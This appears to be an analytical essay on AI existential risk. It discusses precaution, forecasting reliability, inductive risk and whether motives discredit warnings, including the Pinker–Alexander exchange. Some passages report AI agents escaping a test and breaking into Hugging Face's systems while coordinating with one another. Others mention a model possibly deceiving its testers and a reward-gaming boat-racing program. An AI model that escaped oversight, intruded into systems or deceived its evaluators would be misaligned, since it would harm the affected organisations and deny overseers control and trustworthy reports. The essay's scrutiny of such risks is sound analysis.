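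*In Harm's Way*, a 2005 review in America Magazine, accuses Sunstein of inconsistency. It argues that if nuclear accidents are a tiny risk, the industry doesn't need the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident. If they are a catastrophic risk, it argues, Sunstein should not promote both nuclear energy and a principle against catastrophes. But a risk can be both very unlikely and catastrophic, and someone who takes it seriously may still accept it if the alternatives are worse. The review's objection about justice is stronger, because the people who profit from a risk are often not the ones who suffer from it.

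In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends buying an *option* when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood. An investor who buys an option pays a little now for the right to make a deal later. Similarly, a government that doesn't yet know whether it will need to prevent a harm can pay now for the ability to do so later.

Suppose that pausing AI development would cost 20 and prevent a loss of 1,000, and that the risk now looks like 1 per cent. A pause would save only 10 on average, so it isn't worth the cost. But suppose tests next year will show whether the risk is 10 per cent or zero, with a one-in-ten chance that it is 10 per cent. If the tests show the higher risk, a pause will save 100 on average for a cost of 20, a net gain of 80. Being able to wait for the tests and then pause is therefore worth a tenth of that, or 8. A government should be willing to pay up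 to 8 now for the staff, laws and technical means to order a pause quickly.

The AI Kill Switch Act is an attempt to create such an option. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives before the disaster and the switch still works when someone needs it. A frightened person who doubts either condition has a good argument for acting earlier.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

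The threshold rule gives strange results when the loss is large enough. Suppose human extinction would prevent ten million billion future people from living. If those lives count as much as present ones, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. A government could then justify a precaution certain to kill 9,000 people.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if the chance that God exists is small, because they could gain an eternity of happiness. Yudkowsky invented a similar puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. He is almost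 certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts.

Ignoring every risk at or below some limit, such as one in a million, would let us dismiss the mugger's claim. But small risks add up. A company that released 10,000 models, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, would create a total risk of about 1 per cent, even though no single model exceeded the limit.

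A better answer is that refusing to pay the mugger has an equally tiny chance of saving just as many people, for some reason nobody has thought of. Likewise, a precaution that might reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion might instead increase it by two in a trillion. If nobody has evidence about which effect is larger, the huge number of lives at stake gives no reason to prefer either option.

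Most of the argument about AI concerns much larger probabilities. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is right, the expected number of deaths from AI is about 30 million, not counting anyone not yet born. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1 per cent risk of billions of deaths would have drastic implications for policy, so they think it matters a great deal whether anyone can justify the figure.

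### Whether governments can use estimates of extinction risk

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence to support such an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the danger from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from the physics how often larger ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI technology and its regulation will develop.

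That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

People often trust a forecaster's judgement because of her past record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a past record does not justify this trust when the forecasts are about rare disasters. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second also knows them but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 per cent. The two would have almost identical scores on ordinary questions. Showing reliably that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

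They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages overestimates.

Their final objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they don't think an unexplained guess is good enough. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction.

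Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman thinks that assigning probabilities is useful even for unique or rare events, and that those probabilities can inform policy.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger objection, that uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restrictions would increase the risk of extinction. That claim is a forecast about something that has never happened, and without an estimate of *p*, nobody can confidently say that *q* is larger. The reader added that policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high.

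Another reader asked what forecasters assume people will do when they give these probabilities. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable. This is a serious problem for the threshold rule, which requires the difference between the risk with and without a precaution. A single figure for the chance of doom doesn't give that difference. Some of the worried forecasters in the 2023 project had lowered their estimates because governments were responding to the danger, so someone might oppose precautions by citing a low estimate that depends on those same precautions.

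Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they do not examine reasons why the estimates might be too low. Placing the burden there is fair if the alternative to a restriction is leaving people alone. But if AI might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people could equally demand that AI companies prove their products are safe. Sunstein's objection applies to both demands, since each side can point to a danger the other has not ruled out.

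A government needs to know only whether the risk is high enough to justify a precaution, and sometimes a very rough estimate is enough. If a precaution is worth taking at a risk of 0.1 per cent, it doesn't matter whether the true risk is 1 or 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger against expensive and dangerous precautions, where the decision depends on the exact number, than against cheap ones, especially those with other benefits. Requiring companies to test whether their models can break into computers, for example, would be useful even if the risk of extinction were one in a million.

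Some policies can also produce the missing evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. They recommend starting with rules that help people identify and study the dangers, and list 15 aims for such rules. They also note that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is insincere.

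*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that policymakers may also need to change safety standards as soon as early tests reveal a dangerous ability, before the final results arrive. It recommends paying particular attention to failures that could spread quickly from one system to others, because delay does more damage when harm grows exponentially.

### How the cost of a mistake affects the evidence needed

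Scientists face a similar decision whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

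Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk that size amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average. Other physicists said they had already ruled the disaster out, so it is unclear whether anyone used this limit.

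Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term Carl Hempel introduced. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists should consider the consequences of such errors throughout their work. For any given test, a scientist who wants fewer false alarms must accept more misses. Reducing both requires improving the test, for example by studying more animals.

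Institutions make this choice differently. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas points out that an emergency department would rather treat many healthy people for suspected heart attacks than send one real case home, while a criminal court would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which researchers examined slides of rats' livers for cancer. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer may cause needless regulation, while counting none may leave people exposed to a poison. People who wanted weaker water-quality standards in Maine later used an industry-sponsored review of the slides, and they succeeded.

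AI researchers have to make similar judgements. A model under test may give a false answer that could be deception or an ordinary mistake. If testers count every doubtful case as deception, they may delay a harmless model, and if they count none, they may approve a dangerous one. They should choose a standard with both errors in mind and report it, so that readers with different priorities can recount the cases using their own.

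Some philosophers think scientists should leave such decisions to others. A tester could report a 20 per cent chance that the model was deceiving her and let the government decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability still has to decide whether she has enough evidence for it. This is not entirely convincing, because she can say how uncertain she is without claiming to have settled anything. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results.

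None of this allows a scientist to believe whatever would be safest. Douglas agrees with Hempel that values cannot support a hypothesis or count against it. The horror of extinction is a good reason to investigate a doubtful test result and to postpone a release in the meantime, but it does not make the result more likely to be evidence of deception.

### Scientists who avoid drama

People who warn of disaster are often accused of exaggerating. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) examined whether climate scientists had exaggerated and concluded that they had more often understated. The researchers call this tendency *erring on the side of least drama*.

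They relied mainly on earlier comparisons of forecasts by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures rose about as much as expected, in the upper part of the predicted range. The panel's first report, in 1990, had predicted too much warming.

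The IPCC's 2007 report predicted that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because models could not predict it reliably. Soon afterwards, some scientists gave estimates as high as two metres. Leaving out an effect that nobody can calculate can mislead readers, even though it may look cautious, because anyone who takes the total at face value will assume that the effect is zero.

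Brysse and colleagues think one cause is that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion. A dramatic result provokes strong feelings, so scientists demand more evidence for it than for a dull one. Scientists are also criticized for false alarms. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A comparable hole appeared over the Arctic in 2011.

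Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, calls the examples "weak tea" in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) and says they mostly show that scientists prefer effects they can quantify. He also lists scientists who made dramatic predictions with little basis, including some who expected Arctic sea ice to vanish soon and others who expected global cooling. He and other critics objected to the sea-ice forecasts because the physics was poor, not because they disliked drama. A climate researcher quoted by Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, also says that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

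Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a small share of all climate predictions and that several causes could explain the pattern. They give fairly good evidence that some important forecasts were too low, but much weaker evidence that a dislike of drama was the cause.

The same bias could affect people who assess AI. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports. Coxon describes a similar gap among senior AI researchers. Experts in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress, but this is weaker evidence of the bias because those underestimates were about AI's abilities, not its harms.

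But AI researchers don't all share the habits of climate scientists. Many work for companies that attract investors by promising to transform the world, and some have become famous by predicting catastrophe, so dramatic claims may help their careers more than hurt them. An AI company could check whether its staff overstate or understate the risk by comparing what they say in public with estimates they give anonymously.

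## What objectivity asks of both sides

Some people who ask for an objective assessment of AI risk want assessors to set their emotions aside. Others want assessors to treat both sides alike, or to reach the right conclusion. Fear threatens the first goal much more than the other two.

### Detachment, fairness and accuracy

*Detachment* is freedom from emotion, so a frightened person lacks it by definition. Telling her that she isn't detached adds nothing to telling her that she is afraid.

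*Fairness* means applying the same tests to every claim, whichever side it helps. Fear can damage it, because a frightened reader may look for flaws only in reassuring studies. But a good procedure can protect fairness even when people are afraid. In a blinded drug trial, the doctors don't know which patients received the drug, so even a doctor who desperately hopes the drug works can measure the results honestly. An AI company could similarly have people grade answers without telling the graders which model wrote them.

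*Accuracy over time* is how closely someone's judgements match what happens. Experiments and forecasting records bear on whether fear reduces it. They suggest that fear slightly raises estimates of risk on average, and that people who see great danger from AI have been about as accurate on short-term questions as everyone else.

Being calm doesn't guarantee detachment, impartiality or accuracy. A calm person may be full of hope, pride or greed, and so not be detached. A calm examiner can mark down every pupil from a school he dislikes. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has no emotions, but its reading is usually wrong.

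People can also be fair but inaccurate if they apply the same bad test to both sides. Suppose a committee accepts only predictions based on past cases. It would have to reject both the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone and the claim that it will be harmless, since nobody has seen either. Fairness requires that the standard not change depending on who would like the answer. It doesn't require equally strong evidence for every decision, because some mistakes do more harm than others, as philosophers who write about inductive risk point out.

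### Andrew Ng on the rewards of doomsaying

Many critics ask what people who worry about AI risk stand to gain. Andrew Ng gives one of the fullest lists of possible gains in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter for the Halloween issue of the newsletter The Batch. Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an online education company. He almost certainly wrote the letter in 2024, because it mentions SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed that September.

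Ng lists several incentives for frightening people about AI. A company that trains large models can persuade governments to burden its competitors, including those that publish their models openly. An entrepreneur can impress investors by suggesting that a product powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Talk of doom is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours. Anyone who persuades lawmakers to write burdensome rules can then sell help in following them.

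He also describes how people might become alarmists without planning to. They give a mild warning, receive some praise and give a stronger one. After a few rounds they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

Ng mostly declines to use his list. He says any one person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He thinks understanding people's motives is still useful, because it helps him empathise with them and predict what they will do. He also encourages people to declare their own motives, and says he is strongly in favour of the AI community and open source, but he does not mention that he runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

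Ng's advice is better than his list of reasons why people fear AI. Two of those reasons, winning praise and finding it embarrassing to change one's mind, also apply to people who call the danger science fiction. Ng also assumes that the dangers are unrealistic, then explains why well-informed people believe in them. C. S. Lewis named this habit *Bulverism* in 1941, after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother tell her husband that he says so only because he is a man.

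### Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic. In October 2025, after Clark published his speech about the creature in the dark, Sacks wrote on X that the company was using fear-mongering as a strategy of *regulatory capture*, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. He blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, which places most of its duties on AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

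This is a better reply than a declaration of good intentions, because anyone can read the law and see whom it burdens. It doesn't fully answer the charge, since a company with a large safety staff can comply more easily than a big rival without one. But even if Sacks was right about Anthropic's strategy, that wouldn't change the fact that the boat-racing program Clark described went in circles.

Ball's essay in Prospect makes a broader accusation, that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He thinks it has exploited a long tradition of stories about rebellious machines, including Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In his view, boosters and doomers both proclaim AI's awesome power, so critics should challenge how they frame the question as well as their probabilities. His main example is artificial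 general intelligence. He complains that its proponents count only abilities that can be graded or sold, and leave out others such as empathy.

Whoever chooses the definition influences how close the goal seems, so Ball is right to ask who chose it. But an AI system that could break into a hospital's computers would be dangerous whether or not it met anyone's definition of general intelligence. Not all the warnings come from people protecting a business. As Ball notes, Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers.

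People who reassure the public have interests too. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal calls it "extremely silly" to treat Huang as unbiased, because he has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given money to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. He recently backed out of a second donation of $25 million, as Shapira discusses in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

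OpenAI's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to pace AI development, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's president and its chief scientist have therefore supported opposing causes, which makes it hard to say what "OpenAI's motive" is.

The facts also count against the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing. The newsletter Big Technology points out that the warnings of September 2026 led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, just when AI companies needed to grow quickly and were preparing to sell shares to the public. If the warnings were marketing, they failed badly. Big Technology argues that whistleblowers gain more than the companies do, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

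Anyone can find selfish motives on both sides of this debate, which is a good reason not to settle it by judging motives.

### When a motive is relevant

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Outsiders cannot check Coxon's claim that senior researchers are privately afraid, so they can only ask how likely he would be to say so if it were false.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that the researchers are afraid. If a witness would report their fear 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not, his report should raise your estimate to 75 per cent. If his new career depended on alarm and he would report fear 80 per cent of the time even if there were none, his report should raise your estimate only to about 53 per cent. The same calculation applies to an investor who says that nobody in the industry is worried. In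 both cases, the motive weakens the testimony but does not make it evidence for the opposite.

More people sharing an opinion strengthens the case for it only to the extent that they formed it independently. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in the *New York Times* that apocalyptic talk by AI leaders reflects how *rationalists*, members of a movement that Yudkowsky founded, have always talked about AI, rather than secret evidence the leaders have seen. In a post on his own site, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blamed the "eccentric way" a few companies are pursuing AI.

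Singal calls this kind of reasoning "the Weirdo Argument". He agrees that many people in the movement are odd, but denies that this is a reason to discount their claims. He also discloses that he knows some of them and donates to effective altruism, a related movement that tries to make charity more effective. He is right that someone's unusual love life has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But Newport has a point about independence. If many of the people who signed the July letter were persuaded by the same few essays, their signatures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. The same is true of the views of investors who all listen to one podcast.

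As another test of sincerity, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why people who expect doom don't bet against the stock market. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, answered that a valuation that allows for doom still prices large American companies at about 20 times expected yearly profits, the same as their actual price.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this could happen. If companies pay out all their profits, their shares are worth about 1/(*r* − *g* + *h*) times next year's profits, where *r* is the return investors require, *g* is how fast profits grow, and *h* is the yearly chance that everything ends. With *r* − *g* at 4 per cent and no chance of doom, the shares are worth 25 times profits. A 1 per cent yearly chance of doom, roughly Hubinger's estimate, reduces this to 20. If AI also makes profits grow one percentage point faster, the figure returns to 25.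 Someone who believes Hubinger can therefore sensibly keep her shares, and she would gain nothing from a bet that paid out only after everyone had died.

An argument differs from testimony because people can check it without trusting whoever made it. Answering an argument by citing the speaker's motives is a form of the *ad hominem* fallacy. If Huang points out that AI systems still depend on people to run power stations, the size of his fortune is irrelevant, because anyone can find out who runs the power stations.

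But many arguments about AI rest partly on testimony. Singal reports that OpenAI let METR investigate the break-in at Hugging Face but seriously restricted what METR could see. If OpenAI argues that its new safeguards would have prevented the attack, outsiders can check the reasoning. But they have to trust OpenAI about the records METR didn't see, so the company's interest in looking safe is relevant.

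Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes how mostly left-leaning critics reflexively responded to Coxon by saying the industry was just trying to scare people. The article concedes that they may be right, but considers the response too easy because it confirms what they already believe. Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models, gave a more useful reply. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found his account of how people at the two companies think both plausible and disturbing.

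### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. The subtitle says that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, says Pinker dismissed such debates as a spectator sport. He argued again that stories of AI destroying humanity confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He found it ironic that many of the people driving this race had warned of the danger. He takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints.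 He recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control.

The admission about recklessness matters more than the one about capability, because Pinker's case in 2018 had relied partly on engineers being careful.

Alexander replied with his own letter, first addressing Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Pinker had written that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

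Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no good reason to think it would stop just short of human ability. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests of very different skills. He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size can mean height, width or weight, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

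Pinker had already responded to part of this in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Hanania quotes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but compares a general intelligence score to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works or show that anyone can build a supercar. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* also objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps, which people assume when they draw a straight line from one model to the next.

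Alexander needs only a ranking, not equal steps. People could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice long before they had thermometers. But a ranking can't show where progress will end. The numbers ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on keep rising but never reach 1. Alexander is right that this gives no reason to put the limit at human level, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above that level either. Pinker's point about experiments is also serious, because even a brilliant system cannot deduce the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. How much this would slow AI down depends on how many experiments it needs and how quickly it can run them.

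Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023, by Alexander's account, Pinker noted that AI systems still could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Aaronson, who took part in the 2022 discussions, recalled that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

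This record is a fair criticism of Pinker's forecasts about capability, and he has partly conceded it. But his opponent chose the examples, and a proper comparison would include all the predictions both men made. The record also has no bearing on Pinker's claim that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

Pinker and Alexander disagreed more bitterly about each other's conduct. By Alexander's account, Pinker apologised for any offence his social media posts had caused, but denied making personal attacks and said he had mainly offered reasonable arguments. Alexander agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, and said he had proposed one only because duelling was illegal. He also called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

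Pinker had mixed argument with insult before. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced his complaint that people who worry about AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions. They can answer that argument by defending the assumptions. He added that they share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with rationalists and effective altruists. The remark about membership is not evidence that any assumption is false.

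Stafforini's *Steven Pinker* quotes good advice from Alexander about this kind of quarrel. Replying to people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI, Alexander advised them to treat Pinker as a black box that sometimes produces arguments for them to evaluate. On that advice, whether Pinker has behaved honourably doesn't matter to readers who can judge his arguments, but it does matter to those who can't and who believe that AI is safe because a famous Harvard professor said so.

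Alexander and Pinker also disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 per cent, and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Pinker could support the research without accepting that estimate, but they would have to argue about the size of the risk when considering the agreement.

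### Five standards for worried and unworried claims

Both sides could agree to say what evidence would change their minds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody can test that claim directly and survive if it is true, so they need to name evidence that would make them less worried before anyone builds such a system. For example, developers might correctly predict, several times in a row, how a more capable system will behave before they train it.

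On the other side, Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI was a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of science fiction. In Agar and Vilaça's terms, he thinks the causes of the worry are extrinsic. He compared the risk to the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. But alien landings have no precedent, even on a small scale, whereas AI agents have already escaped from a test and broken into a company. If Kaplan thinks this evidence is too weak, he should say what evidence would be strong enough.

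They should also **separate how likely a catastrophe is from how bad it would be**. Coxon wrote that no other human activity poses "this level of danger". He could mean that a catastrophe from AI is more likely than one from nuclear weapons, that it would be worse, or both, and the two claims need different evidence.

People who are unworried about AI make the same mistake in reverse. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible it sounds, since AI could help with vaccines, asteroids and climate change. Suppose other dangers give humanity a 2 per cent chance of extinction this century, and AI is certain to help by halving that to 1 per cent. If AI also adds a 3 per cent chance of its own, the total rises to about 4 per cent. AI would then double the risk of extinction, even though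 it would be far more likely to help humanity than to destroy it.

A third standard is to **discount equally for self-interest** on both sides. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for controls on chip exports to China. A slowdown would cost Anthropic money, which makes his call more credible, but the controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Huang's reassurances protect Nvidia's sales. Readers can check whether they are applying this standard by imagining each man making the other's statement. Anyone who would find Huang persuasive if he called for a slowdown is giving weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, and should give Amodei's call the same weight.

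People on both sides should **record forecasts** that can turn out to be wrong. Pinker's doubt that AI would "improve exponentially" named no measure, and Alexander's prediction about GPT-9 has no date. A better question would be whether, by the end of 2028, an AI agent acting against its developer's instructions will cause damage worth $1 billion. Suppose a worried forecaster says 30 per cent and an unworried one says 5 per cent. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

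| | It happens | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Worried (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Unworried (5%) | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

One question is little evidence of who forecasts better. If each forecaster repeated their answer on many such questions, the worried one would have the better average score when more than 17.5 per cent of the events happened.

Big Technology says the risk of extinction is "completely unquantifiable", and Talking Points Memo compares insiders' percentages to late-night student talk. If they are right, calling the risk negligible is also unjustified, because that is an estimate too.

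Finally, both sides should let outsiders check their claims. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes some of the messages the agents wrote to one another. Singal quotes a file name in which one agent asked another to accept a "sacrifice", and treats it as evidence of self-sacrifice. A sceptic can read the same file name and ask whether it was only a label for a process that was about to stop. Companies that say their systems are safe should allow the same kind of scrutiny, which OpenAI made harder by limiting METR's access.

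The outsiders also need expertise in the relevant field. Marcus complains that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. A virologist, for example, would be a better judge of both alarming and reassuring claims about whether an AI system could help someone make a deadly virus.

People can abuse the demand for outside criticism. In *Escaping The "Outside Criticism" Trap*, Alexander describes how to discredit anyone by accusing them of ignoring their critics. If they name critics they have learned from, the accuser says those critics were too similar to them and demands more distant ones. Eventually everyone reaches a critic they don't take seriously, and the accuser claims to have been right all along. Alexander, a psychiatrist, for example, listens carefully to colleagues who prefer a different drug, a little to Freudians and hardly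 at all to Scientologists.

An AI company and its opponents can avoid disputes over who should examine a model by choosing the examiners before anyone knows what they will say. If each side names three people it trusts and rejects one of the other's choices, four remain. Neither side can then easily complain that the examiners were the wrong kind of outsiders if it dislikes the result.
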